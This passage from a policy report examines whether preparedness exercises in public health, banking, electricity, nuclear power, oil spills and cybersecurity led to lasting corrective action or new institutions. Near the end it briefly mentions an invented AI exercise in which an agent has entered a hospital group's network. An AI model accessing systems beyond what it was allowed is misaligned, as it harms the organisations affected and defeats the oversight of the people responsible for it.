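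Few governments publish completion rates for corrective actions, so auditors tend to check whether anyone tracks the actions at all. In its 2009 report *National Preparedness*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that officials were not tracking corrective actions from the national exercise programme systematically, although the programme's guidance required it. In a May 2020 report with the same main title, GAO found that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for fewer than a third of the disasters since January 2017. The case for learning lessons should have been easier to make after these real disasters than after an exercise.

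European evidence shows a similar pattern. Goniewicz, van der Wal and colleagues (2026), in *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, examined 35 public documents on health security in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. They cite an interim synthesis by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), which found that about half of the first 15 countries it assessed held exercises regularly. Countries did not always turn the lessons into formal corrective actions. Lithuania, for instance, often took part in exercises with many organisations, but its assessment recommended developing a systematic process for putting the lessons into national plans.

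Goniewicz and colleagues warn against reading their results as a measure of performance. A single researcher did the original coding, and a country may have a good system for corrective actions that it doesn't describe publicly. They also had only three coded observations on learning after exercises and emergencies, two of which recorded gaps.

Even a reliable completion rate can mislead because it gives every action the same weight, so a briefing paper counts as much as a national expansion of social care. Organisations also have an incentive to finish the easy items first, which makes early progress look better than it is. By January 2020, the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had completed a draft bill and some work on managing excess deaths. It had not finished its plans for a surge in demand on hospitals and social care, which would have been much harder to put into practice.

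### Plans and reports as reassurance

The sociologist Lee Clarke offers a less charitable explanation for unfinished work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he argues that organisations sometimes write "fantasy documents", plans meant to persuade others, and themselves, that they can control a danger when they don't know how. His examples include plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill in open water and for protecting civilians in a nuclear war.

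Clarke's argument depends on how much relevant experience an organisation has. A fire service that plans for house fires can compare the plan with thousands of real ones. Nobody had comparable experience of evacuating cities under nuclear attack, so planners likened it to something familiar, such as evacuating people before a hurricane, which only made the task look manageable. On this view, a plan's real purpose is to satisfy regulators, politicians or the public, and it can do that even if nobody could carry it out.

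The political scientist Thomas Birkland extended the argument to reports written after disasters. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) argues that many "lessons learned" reports exist mainly to show that an organisation has done something. They are often written too quickly to establish what caused the failure, and some writers use the disaster to promote policies they already favoured. Birkland would say that a lesson listed in a report has only been observed, and that learning requires evidence of a change in policy or behaviour. The same objection applies to after-action reports from exercises.

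Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he was reassured to hear about Exercise Cygnus and the readiness board, because there was a structure with resources to deal with the problem. But the board stopped meeting for a year while he was in office. The inquiry found that officials used jargon and euphemism to disguise unfinished tasks, and that exercises and reports had become ends in themselves.

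But the Cygnus report is a poor example of a fantasy document. It described the country's preparations as inadequate, and the government withheld it from many of the people who would have had to respond, rather than using it to calm the public. The false comfort came later, from the existence of a board. Busy ministers and overstretched officials can produce that result without intending to mislead anyone, and the evidence on Cygnus fits neglect better than a deliberate attempt to reassure the public.

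Comparisons between countries give Clarke some further support. Goniewicz and colleagues cite an analysis of 177 countries in which scores for pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with COVID-19 infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Other studies reach different results depending on which outcome they measure and what they adjust for. The analysis does not establish that the plans were empty, because the scores may have measured the wrong capabilities, or governments may have failed to use capabilities they had.

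One way to judge whether a plan is realistic is to check what its authors gave up for it. In the invented case, the agency would have to pay for night shifts, and an owner would have to put other work aside. A plan that requires no sacrifice from its authors deserves suspicion, although an easy correction, such as publishing the right phone number, can be genuine.

### What partial follow-up achieved

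Unfinished follow-up can still be useful. The draft influenza bill from the work after Cygnus saved British officials time by giving them a starting point for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week in March 2020. The benefit was limited, because ministers imposed the lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law.

Louisiana officials told the congressional investigators that they had used planning from the Pam exercise for the points where rescuers would bring people and the sites where medical teams would treat them. Rescue was still badly disorganised, and nobody can say how many people these arrangements saved. But the arrangements existed because planners had started work before they had the money to finish it.

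A small English exercise in March 2015 preceded a more lasting change. It tested whether four hospital centres could treat several Ebola patients at once, and the centres reported serious difficulties treating more than one. Shortly afterwards the health service created its High Consequence Infectious Diseases Programme, which commissioned four new treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each. However, a health service witness said the main reason for the programme was the continuing threat of diseases such as MERS and avian influenza, so the exercise may have contributed little more than details. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls the programme a notable success for small outbreaks, but eight beds were far too few for a pandemic.

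Some countries improved without a formal corrective-action process. Cyprus held no formal after-action review of COVID-19, but it changed its disease surveillance after officials reflected on the pandemic, according to Goniewicz and colleagues. Yellowhammer, the UK government's planning for a no-deal Brexit, delayed other preparations but also unintentionally helped the pandemic response. Ministers said that the roughly 15,000 staff recruited for it could later work on the pandemic, and the government had learned more about its medical supply chains.

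None of these is as complete as Sheltered Harbor, the American banks' scheme for protecting account records, which followed a series of exercises. But they suggest that an organisation should start with pieces that are useful on their own. A draft law or a list of rescue points can help before the rest of the plan is ready, but a duty desk cannot run with only part of the legal authority it needs.

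Britain has since tried to repair the cycle. Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, involved every government department and lasted several weeks. A minister told the House of Lords that the exercise followed a recommendation by the COVID-19 inquiry, and promised one major exercise a year with published findings, according to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. Early findings from Pegasus informed the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (March 2026), which schedules improvements in England up to 2030. This time the plan came with money, about £1 billion for health protection measures, according to the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

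The UK government has scheduled the full Pegasus report for winter 2026, about a year after the exercise and well past the three months that the inquiry recommended. Until the government publishes it, outsiders cannot match the findings to the promised actions. The new strategy replaces the one from 2011, which officials were supposed to refresh after Cygnus. That corrective action took more than nine years and came after a pandemic and a public inquiry.

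## Standing arrangements that followed exercises in finance and electricity

American banks created an organisation in response to a finding from an exercise in less than two years. In 2015 they rehearsed a cyberattack that disabled both critical systems and the backups. In November 2016 the industry announced Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit that set a standard for keeping an extra copy of customer records where attackers could not reach it. It operated for about ten years, and its board has now decided to close it.

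Electricity companies have a comparable scheme for lending each other cybersecurity specialists, although there is weaker evidence that exercises caused it. Two other series of financial exercises, Quantum Dawn in the United States and Waking Shark in Britain, have mostly led to recommendations and more exercises.

### The exercise behind Sheltered Harbor

The Hamilton Series exercises are one-day, invitation-only events at the US Treasury, according to FS-ISAC, the finance industry's information sharing and analysis centre. A Treasury official quoted in FedScoop's *Bank regulators briefed on Treasury-led cyber drill* said the Treasury leads the series and coordinates it with regulators. The regulators hear the results through a committee of federal and state supervisors that meets three or four times a year.

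One Hamilton exercise copied the attack on Sony Pictures. On 24 November 2014, hackers erased the film studio's computer systems, and the backups failed too. Sony needed 27 days to restore basic operations, according to Sheltered Harbor's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025), and few bank customers would wait that long for their money.

Banks were exposed to the same kind of attack because many ran two copies of their main system side by side, so that one could take over at once if the other failed. Corrupted data can pass from one copy to the other, as Carlos Recalde, then president of Sheltered Harbor, explained in *The Best Defense is a Plan C* (2020). A regulator that then closed the bank might not know who held which account or how much was in it. The bankers also realised that an attack on even a fairly small firm could frighten customers of healthy banks into withdrawing their savings, according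 to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Aims to Thwart a Hacking Nightmare for 401(k)s* (2018).

After the Treasury ran the exercise, the industry set up Sheltered Harbor. Sheltered Harbor's slides list its founders as leading financial institutions, national trade associations, clearing houses and core service providers (the companies that run account systems for many banks). The slides do not name the people or committee that decided to create it. The law firm Davis Polk, which advised on the formation, describes it as a limited liability company under the auspices of FS-ISAC. ABA Banking Journal's *FS-ISAC Announces New Cyber Resilience Initiative* (2016) reported that FS-ISAC unveiled it on 22 November 2016.

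### How the vault works and who pays for it

Sheltered Harbor's standard protects two basic services. Customers must be able to see their balances, and they must be able to get at some of their money. Suppose malware destroys a regional bank's account system and every backup on a Tuesday afternoon. Going by the 2025 slides and the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*, the scheme would work roughly like this:

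1. On Monday night the bank copies its customers' account data, in a format common to all participants, into an encrypted vault. Nobody can alter the contents, and the vault is separate from the bank's own systems and backups.
2. On Tuesday the bank's engineers start their ordinary disaster recovery plan. While they are still working out what has gone wrong, the bank issues a "heads-up" that it may need the vault.
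3. When the ordinary plan fails to meet its recovery times, the bank activates its Sheltered Harbor plan. Staff prepare the restoration platform, an outside system that the bank chose in advance.
4. Once somebody with the authority approves it, the platform loads Monday night's data and customers regain access to their accounts.
5. The platform keeps serving customers until the bank has rebuilt its own systems.

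Tuesday's payments would presumably be missing from Monday's copy, so the scheme is only a stopgap until the firm fully recovers. In 2018 it relied on a "buddy system", in which two firms each promised to give the other's customers access within about 24 hours if the other was stricken, according to ThinkAdvisor. The pairs rehearsed this with sample data. A service provider could also fill this role, according to *Gimme Shelter*, an article from ICBA, the community banks' trade association. Independent auditors check certified participants every year.

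Members pay for all of this. Fiserv, which supplies technology to banks, says the participation fee depends on an institution's number of accounts and total deposits. The American Bankers Association calls the fees "minimal", but each bank also has to build its vault and run it every night.

About 50 firms had joined Sheltered Harbor by January 2018, and they held roughly two-thirds of US retail bank accounts. By June 2025 it had more than 150 participants, with about 72% of US deposit accounts. If those measures are comparable, tripling the number of participants added only five or six percentage points of coverage, evidently because the largest banks had joined early. FS-ISAC had nearly 7,000 members in 2018, so even allowing for those that were not eligible, most small firms seem to have stayed out. This is a weakness, because the bankers had worried that an attack on a small firm could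 start a run.

No law requires a bank to take part in Sheltered Harbor. But according to the organisation's slides, US banking supervisors mentioned it in their examination handbook in November 2019, and two of them mentioned it again in a joint statement on cyber risk in January 2020. A bank that expects its examiner to ask about data vaults has a good reason to buy one.

### Whether the exercise caused it, and why it is closing

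Several accounts trace Sheltered Harbor to the Hamilton exercises, but they are not fully independent. Recalde ran Sheltered Harbor, and the 2018 article relied on participants. Compliance Week, a trade publication, describes a successful simulation "between public and private sectors" in nearly the same words as Sheltered Harbor's slides, so the two probably share a source. The Treasury official who spoke to FedScoop about another Hamilton exercise would not give details, which makes it hard for outsiders to check these accounts.

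The attack on Sony is the obvious alternative explanation for Sheltered Harbor. ThinkAdvisor says the idea came in 2014, after the hack, whereas Sheltered Harbor dates it to the exercises of 2015. The hack gave every bank a reason to improve its own backups, and some big firms had already kept daily copies in secret mountain sites for years, but those copies were not much help without a working network to load them onto. To adopt a common format and promise to serve a competitor's customers, the banks had to see the danger as shared, and an exercise with many of them in the room could plausibly have led them to do so. Sheltered Harbor probably owes its existence to both the hack and the exercises, and without the exercises it might have come later or covered fewer banks.

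Sheltered Harbor also outlasted its first leaders, since a new chief executive took over in January 2018 and Recalde was president by 2020. But its board has since approved closing the organisation and transferring its key assets to FS-ISAC, according to FS-ISAC's undated notice, *Sheltered Harbor Announces Planned Wind-Down*. The specification will be available to all FS-ISAC members, and a group of senior resilience executives from member firms will manage it. The notice gives no reason for the closure. In June 2025, Sheltered Harbor was still inviting firms to join.

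On a generous reading, the standard had become ordinary practice and no longer needed a separate company. Members may instead have no longer wanted to pay a second fee for protection they had never used. Neither the slides nor the notice mentions a bank activating its plan in a real emergency, and the notice does not mention certification. Without yearly audits, only the specification and an organization that owns it would remain, which is more than most exercises leave behind but much less than Sheltered Harbor was in 2025.

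Sheltered Harbor is also one result from many exercises. Its slides describe the Hamilton exercises as quarterly, which would make about 40 over ten years. Banks were still taking part when Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Quietly Test Cyber Defenses at Treasury's Direction* (2022) described some of the largest banks role-playing cyberattacks with the Treasury and sharing information they would once have guarded. The other exercises may have improved plans that nobody has published. Still, one well-known organisation from dozens of exercises is a low rate, even with the Treasury as host and rich companies as participants.

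### Quantum Dawn and the advice that comes back

SIFMA, the trade association of US securities firms, has held eight Quantum Dawn exercises since November 2011. The early ones simulated attacks on share trading. Quantum Dawn VIII, from 4 to 6 November 2025, combined a category 5 hurricane, a severed transatlantic cable, an outage at a company that markets depend on, and a cyberattack by a foreign state. About 1,000 people from public agencies, over 100 financial institutions and other sectors took part, according to SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* (2026), which summarises the after-action report.

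If a recommendation reappears after several years, it may be because nobody carried it out. The table compares the main recommendations from three editions of Quantum Dawn. Those for the fourth come from Deloitte's *Standing Together for Financial Industry Resilience* (2018), and those for the sixth come from SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* page on Quantum Dawn VI.

| Subject | Quantum Dawn IV (2017) | Quantum Dawn VI (2021) | Quantum Dawn VIII (2025) |
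|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with government | Define each agency's role and the information it needs | Prepare other channels in case a regulator goes offline; join SIFMA's directory of contacts | None |
| Plans | Simplify the sector's playbooks | Strengthen response and recovery plans through frequent tests | Plan beyond the last crisis |
| Disconnecting and reconnecting | None | Disconnect infected machines immediately | Integrate and practise disconnection and reconnection |
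| Infrastructure and staff | None | None | Address risks from other companies' infrastructure; spread out people and sites; improve access credentials for essential staff |

Reconnection is the area where work is most clearly unfinished. When a firm has been hacked, its trading partners cut their links to it and need some assurance before they restore them. In 2020 SIFMA published a procedure for this, endorsed by the Treasury, FS-ISAC and more than thirty financial firms. It has five steps: assess, remediate, assure, reconnect and recover. Five years later, the Quantum Dawn VIII exercise still produced a recommendation that firms integrate such procedures and practise them, so many firms apparently hadn't made the procedure part of their routine. SIFMA published an updated version, the *Reconnection Framework* (2025), in December 2025, only a month after the exercise, so work on it had probably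 started earlier.

The financial sector has made partial progress on advice about contact with government. After Quantum Dawn IV, Deloitte recommended defining what each public agency does in an attack. Quantum Dawn V, in 2019, brought together the members of a Global Directory, which lists important organisations and their crisis contacts. Two years later, SIFMA urged firms to join it. Listing contacts is easier than agreeing on who is responsible for what, though somebody has to keep the list current. SIFMA did use the directory in Quantum Dawn VI.

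The comparison has limits because each edition uses a new scenario. Quantum Dawn VIII may have produced no headline recommendation about agencies' roles because the agencies had settled those roles, or because its scenario, which involved a hurricane and a cable, raised other problems. Some of the advice is also open-ended. A firm can always test its recovery plan again, for example, so that recommendation could be repeated whether or not anybody had followed it.

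The series itself meets the report's standard for a repeating programme. It has run for 14 years, even as the outside companies that helped run it and wrote its reports changed. Apart from the directory, there is little evidence that it has created anything lasting.

### Waking Shark II

On 12 November 2013 about 220 people gathered in London for Waking Shark II, a four-hour exercise that simulated three days of a hostile state's cyberattack on wholesale markets. Fourteen firms and six operators of market infrastructure took part, along with the Treasury, the Bank of England and other authorities. Chris Keeling's *Waking Shark II Desktop Cyber Exercise Report to participants* made four recommendations.

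The most ambitious recommendation arose because participants noticed that nobody coordinated communication across the whole sector. They suggested giving the job to an industry body, possibly the British Bankers' Association. The recommendation was only that "consideration will be given to the identification of a single coordination body", which could be carried out in full without choosing one. Nobody was made responsible for it beyond the sector in general, and the only deadline was a promise to make progress in 2014.

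The recommendation on regulators was firmer. Two new regulators had recently replaced the Financial Services Authority, which had supervised Northern Rock, and some firms did not know they had to report an attack to both. The regulators were to make sure that firms understood this. The other two recommendations were to keep improving an online platform for sharing information about attacks, and to remind firms to tell the police. No police had attended the exercise, and Keeling suspected that some participants thought posting on the platform counted as telling the police.

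The government and industry launched the platform in March 2013, before the exercise. The exercise gave many members their first experience of using it and led more firms to join.

The effect on testing is less clear. Keeling passed participants' suggestions to a Sector Exercising Group, "newly established" under an existing body for operational resilience. The group was to consider shorter exercises on single problems and harder scenarios. This made it responsible for the findings, but Keeling does not say that it was created because of Waking Shark II.

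One aim of Waking Shark II was to assess whether firms had acted on the lessons of Waking Shark I, which included reviewing their own response procedures. But the organisers chose not to test individual firms, and Keeling does not say how many had done the review. He reports that participants thought the exercise had met all its objectives, then again advises firms to review their procedures. He also notes that the large audience of 200 people, and possibly the presence of the authorities, stifled discussion. Firms that had ignored the earlier lessons were therefore unlikely to admit it there.

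On this record, Waking Shark II made an existing platform better known and may have cleared up a misunderstanding about reporting. The new coordination body was still an idea when Keeling wrote, and the list of work for 2014 is not evidence that anyone carried it out.

### How electricity companies lend each other cyber staff

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) is a group of utility chief executives and trade association leaders that deals with the US government. It set up the Cyber Mutual Assistance programme, which lets a utility ask others for help after a cyberattack.

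The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's (ESCC) *Cyber Mutual Assistance Program* attributes the decision to create the program to lessons from "major destructive cyber incidents overseas" and from exercises in North America. Another ESCC document gives the same two sources. The most likely exercise is GridEx, which the electricity industry's information sharing and analysis center holds every two years to rehearse cyber and physical attacks on the grid. The most obvious incident is the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. Both fit the descriptions, although neither document names them.

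Real attacks and exercises probably both contributed to the Cyber Mutual Assistance programme, but nobody has shown how much the exercises added. The American Public Power Association's *What Is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* (2026) says that the programme has existed for ten years, so it began in about 2016, soon after the attack on Ukraine. The dates can't show whether an exercise also prompted it, because GridEx takes place every two years and almost anything the industry created would have followed one fairly closely.

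The design of the cyber programme came from the help utilities have given each other after storms for decades, and the ESCC calls the programme a natural extension of that practice. The industry therefore already had a model, and companies were used to asking each other for help. Even so, the details took a while to work out, and *ESCC Initiatives* (2017) still described a task force to develop the cyber version.

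Joining is free, but a utility must name a coordinator and sign a mutual non-disclosure agreement. After an attack, the utility sends out a request, and other members decide whether and how to help. According to the American Public Power Association, members may lend specialists, and the utility that receives the help reimburses their costs. Members also meet in person twice a year and hold exercises together. The non-disclosure agreement matters more here than it would after a storm, because a borrowed security specialist, unlike a borrowed line crew, may see exactly how another company's defences failed.

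The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's *ESCC Brochure* puts the programme's membership at more than 190 organisations serving over 85% of US electricity and natural gas customers. The programme has lasted, but there is little public evidence that it works. It is unclear whether any member has borrowed staff after a real attack. The council and the association explain how to ask for help but do not point to a well-known case, and the non-disclosure agreement gives members a reason not to disclose one.

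The programme might also fail in the worst case, a cyberattack that exploits software used across the industry. A storm damages one region and leaves crews free in others, but such an attack could hit many utilities at once, and each would want to keep its own specialists. Because helping is voluntary, the programme is likely to be most useful when only one utility is in trouble.

### Hosts, narrow tasks and members' money

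Sheltered Harbor and Cyber Mutual Assistance both started inside an organisation that already had members and meetings. FS-ISAC could provide a parent company for Sheltered Harbor, and it took over the specification when Sheltered Harbor closed. But an existing organisation is not enough by itself. At the time of Waking Shark II, British finance had at least four groups for sharing information or coordinating in a crisis, and none of them was responsible for speaking to the whole sector.

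It also helped that the task was small enough to finish. A bank and its auditor can both tell whether the bank has a vault, and it is equally clear whether a utility has signed the non-disclosure agreement. By contrast, when Deloitte recommended clear roles for industry bodies and public agencies, it was asking many organisations to agree on something with no price and no obvious end point.

Banks and utilities also benefit individually from joining these schemes. A certified bank protects its own customers' records and gets a seal to show them, while a utility can request expert help and pays nothing until it needs it. By contrast, a single body to coordinate communications would have benefited every British bank, including those that had not contributed to it.

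Pressure from supervisors is less clearly necessary. American supervisors' published references to Sheltered Harbor begin in 2019, about three years after its launch, so they may have helped it grow but cannot explain why the banks founded it. However, the banks knew that regulators were hearing the results of the Hamilton exercises, and that may have been enough pressure to prompt them to act. Cyber Mutual Assistance seems to have recruited its members without any supervisor expecting them to join.

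Sheltered Harbor probably had more difficulty persuading members to keep paying, because its vaults needed work every night for an emergency that might never come. Cyber Mutual Assistance costs its members very little in a quiet year, which probably helps explain why it is still running. The drawback of this low-cost arrangement is that the programme has no specialists on standby and cannot order anyone to send one.

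A duty desk like the one in the invented AI exercise would be hard to fund in either of these ways. It needs staff every night, so it would be expensive even in quiet years. Developers would pay the fees, but a warning at two in the morning would mainly benefit the hospital group whose network the agent had entered. Developers might still contribute to protect their reputations or to avoid stricter rules. If they refused, a government would have to pay for the desk or make them pay.

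## Exercises required by law, and institutions founded after disasters

US law requires companies that run nuclear plants or handle large amounts of oil to rehearse their response to an accident on a fixed schedule. These exercise programmes have run for decades, far longer than Sheltered Harbor lasted. In both industries, though, the disaster came first, then the law and then the exercises. If that order is typical, exercises are mostly set up by institutions that already exist, and seldom lead anyone to found a new one.

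### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to ANS's *The Kemeny Commission Report from the pages of Nuclear News*, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate, headed by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Pate recounts in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* that the commission concluded that obeying government rules did not guarantee safety and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards.

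US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. *Our history*, from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, says INPO was formally established that December in response to the recommendations of the presidential commission on the accident. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says the utilities' chief executives incorporated INPO before the commission published its final report. The companies may have anticipated the recommendations, or the two accounts may refer to different legal steps. Neither account credits an exercise with INPO's founding.

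Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, although membership is voluntary, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The utilities had a strong reason to watch each other, because a second accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. That reason may be weaker for newer companies, and an institution founded after a disaster may have trouble recruiting people who don't remember it. E&E News reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining, and Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes INPO's efforts to show what it could offer new entrants.

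The accident also changed the government's rules. In August 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a plant's licence depend on adequate emergency plans for both the site and the surrounding area, and required exercises to test those plans. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2005), the NRC and FEMA signed a memorandum that November dividing the work between them, and later versions replaced it.

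### How a nuclear exercise works and what failure can cost

Each plant must hold an evaluated exercise every two years, and so must the state, tribal and local governments around it, according to the NRC's *Emergency Exercise Schedule*. An exercise runs roughly like this:

1. The plant's operator writes a scenario and submits it to the NRC. Before the exercise, inspectors check that the NRC has evaluated it, under the procedure in the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2016).
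2. On the day, plant staff respond to the simulated accident, judge how serious it is and alert officials outside, who decide whether to tell residents to shelter or leave. NRC headquarters and regional staff usually take part in four full-scale exercises a year.
3. NRC inspectors evaluate the plant, and FEMA grades the state and local response. Both agencies work from the NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019). FEMA does not judge the plant's own plans, under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations.
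4. The operator holds a formal critique. The inspectors judge whether it found and will correct its own weaknesses, and the NRC budgets 80 to 85 hours for the whole inspection.
5. If the off-site response fell short, the governments may have to repeat part of it in a remedial exercise. FEMA charges the operator for its own work on the repeat, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020).

The NRC's inspection of the critique gives the operator a reason to be honest. Inspectors want staff to report their mistakes, and if staff overlook one, the NRC has a second problem to write up. The banks at Waking Shark II had no comparable reason to admit in front of their regulators that they had ignored earlier lessons.

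The most serious penalty is closure. Under section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations, if the agency finds that preparedness around a plant is inadequate and nobody corrects the problem within four months, the commissioners decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action. FEMA can also withdraw its approval of a state's plans, a step that the two agencies' memorandum links to NRC enforcement. One bad exercise is much more likely to lead to a repeat exercise than to a shutdown, but the threat of closure gives the operator a direct interest in whether the county sheriff's department is ready.

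In 1983 Suffolk County decided that people could not safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. Another part of the Code of Federal Regulations allows a plant to load fuel and run at up to 5% of its power before the agencies have reviewed off-site preparedness. Shoreham did run at low power, but it never went into commercial operation. The main reason was the county's refusal rather than a poor performance in an exercise, but the exercise rules have force because a licence can depend on the same emergency plans.

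### From the Exxon Valdez to a national exercise programme

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The president signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, nearly 17 months later. The act requires industry and government officials to hold spill exercises, according to a notice from the offshore safety regulator BSEE (2014).

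A workable programme took another four years. In 1994 four federal agencies adopted guidelines for what became the Preparedness for Response Exercise Program (PREP), according to Hunt and Pond's *PREP Guideline Changes*. A company that completes the exercises in the guidelines meets its exercise duties to all four agencies, although the EPA notes that companies can comply in other ways. The original guidelines had incident management teams exercise every year as part of a three-year cycle, according to Hart Energy, and companies at complex sites must test their response to a worst-case spill.

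PREP has also survived a reorganisation. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the government broke up one of PREP's four founding agencies, the Minerals Management Service, which had overseen offshore drilling. BSEE took over its role in PREP and, with the U.S. Coast Guard, EPA and PHMSA, issued the *2016 National Preparedness for Response Exercise Program (PREP) Guidelines*, the third revision since 1994. The exercises could continue without the original agency because a statute required them.

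### The Morris worm and the first computer emergency team

The Morris worm is the closest of these cases to AI. On 2 November 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much faster than he had intended. It infected about 6,000 machines, according to Claims Journal (2015). William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent 72 hours answering questions and coordinating efforts at Berkeley and MIT to stop it.

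Six days after the Morris worm attack of November 1988, the head of DARPA was sent a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team" staffed around the clock, according to Communications of the ACM. On 14 November, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to start the team there. DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 13 December and described it as a prototype for other groups of computer users. The CERT Coordination Center operated for more than three decades.

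The agreement came unusually quickly, twelve days after the incident, because it needed no new law, the sponsor had money, and a suitable host already existed. The task was also modest, since the Software Engineering Institute's *CERT* (1990) described the team as an informally organised group of experts. It also said that the hardest problems for site managers in an emergency were often communication and coordination rather than technical ones. A tabletop exercise exposes this kind of problem, but Scherlis and Squires learned of it from three days of real work.

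The worm resembled an AI incident in that it came from inside the research community, its author lost control of it, and the affected sites belonged to many organisations with no common emergency service. But in 1988 a small research agency could speak for much of the internet, whereas AI developers today are rival companies concerned about legal risk and share prices, so founding a body for them in twelve days would be much harder.

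The three cases are weak evidence of how often disasters lead to new institutions, since these disasters are famous partly for doing so. A fair count would also include accidents after which nothing changed. The cases do show that people can found a lasting institution without holding a joint exercise first.

### Whether Cyber Storm shaped the national cyber plan

Cyber Storm is a test of the opposite order, in which exercises come first. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) held the first of these large simulated cyberattacks in February 2006, three years before anyone drafted the current kind of national response plan. Congress requires the series, according to DHS's *Cyber Storm V* (2016).

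The early exercises led to much corrective action. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) reported that Cyber Storm I had cost about $3.7 million and produced eight broad lessons. One was that US-CERT, the government's cyber response team, received so many questions that it struggled to analyse the attacks while keeping everyone informed. DHS listed 66 activities to address the lessons. By June 2008 the auditors could confirm that DHS had completed 42 of them (64%), and another 16 were under way with no completion date.

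Meanwhile DHS had held Cyber Storm II, in March 2008, for about $6.4 million. It revealed many problems similar to those found in 2006. GAO recommended finishing the outstanding work before the next exercise. According to GAO, DHS had demonstrated by September 2010 that all 66 activities were complete. That is a far better rate than British officials achieved after Exercise Cygnus, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the activities after Cyber Storm included easy ones such as hosting meetings. But DHS had an outside auditor checking its evidence against a deadline, which Cygnus lacked.

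Finishing the list did not solve the problems. Cyber Storm III began on 27 September 2010, and its players again reported that they did not understand which organisations were involved or what each was supposed to do. They also had trouble sharing classified information, as they had in 2006 and 2008, according to DHS's *Cyber Storm III Final Report* (2011).

The exercises' effect on the National Cyber Incident Response Plan is harder to establish. Officials presented the first draft in 2009, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. The first two Cyber Storms had both exposed confusion about roles, which may have helped persuade officials that they needed a plan. However, a White House review of cybersecurity policy had called for an incident response plan that year, which is a more direct explanation.

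Cyber Storm III tested an interim version of the response plan issued that same month. Nextgov's *Results of cyber drill will help shape final version of response plan* (2010) reported that officials would use the lessons to finish the plan later that year. DHS concluded that the plan was a sound framework but that its supporting procedures needed more work. The final version appeared in December 2016, more than six years after the exercise.

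President Obama's July 2016 directive on cyber incidents finally got the plan finished. DHS (2023) says the directive ordered the plan, and that the final text kept key concepts from the 2010 version and added lessons from exercises and real incidents. This is official evidence that exercises influenced the contents, although DHS doesn't say which lesson changed which passage. The delay is strong evidence that an exercise could not get the plan adopted.

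The coordination bodies also existed before the exercise that tested them. DHS opened its National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center (NCCIC) in October 2009, and Cyber Storm III was the first opportunity to test it, according to DHS. The interim plan also relied on a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, in which agencies and companies made joint decisions during a crisis. Cyber Storm III showed that the group's members needed clearer roles and a clearer schedule for their conference calls. According to CISA, DHS held another exercise of the plan in November 2011 with simulated meetings of the group, so DHS did follow up on this finding.

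The 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan remains in effect until CISA releases an update, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is a draft for public comment, and CISA (2024) extended the comment deadline to February 2025. Cyber Storm VI, an exercise held in 2018, was meant to evaluate how well the plan guided a response, as CISA reported at the time. But on its page inviting comments, CISA attributes the draft to changes in cybersecurity and lessons from "historical incidents".

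Cyber Storm has lasted despite its limited influence on the plan. By 2024, the series had run for 18 years under several presidents. The ninth exercise, held that year, had more than 2,200 participants from 300 organisations, according to CISA's *Prepared Together*.

### Why compulsory exercises last, and what compulsion costs

Compulsory exercises were hard to drop even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nuclear operators that could not safely hold theirs in 2020 needed a temporary exemption, and the NRC wrote to them in May and September to explain how to apply. Guidance for NRC staff covered postponing exercises to 2021, and in some cases the off-site part to 2022, but operators still had to make up what they had missed. By contrast, Britain's Pandemic Flu Readiness Board stopped meeting for a year without seeking permission.

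The way the nuclear exercises are funded also helps the programme last. FEMA bills nuclear operators for designing, attending and evaluating the off-site exercises, because the Code of Federal Regulations treats the licence holder as the ultimate beneficiary. The programme therefore doesn't depend wholly on politicians remembering the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The exercises are a cost of keeping the licence, so an operator's managers can't easily cut them to save money.

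A nuclear operator that must pass an exercise has a reason to make it easy. The operator writes the scenario, and everyone knows the date long in advance. If every scenario ends with a large release of radiation, staff learn to expect one and may prepare for the next step before the evidence justifies it. They then perform well in exercises without getting better at judging an unfamiliar accident.

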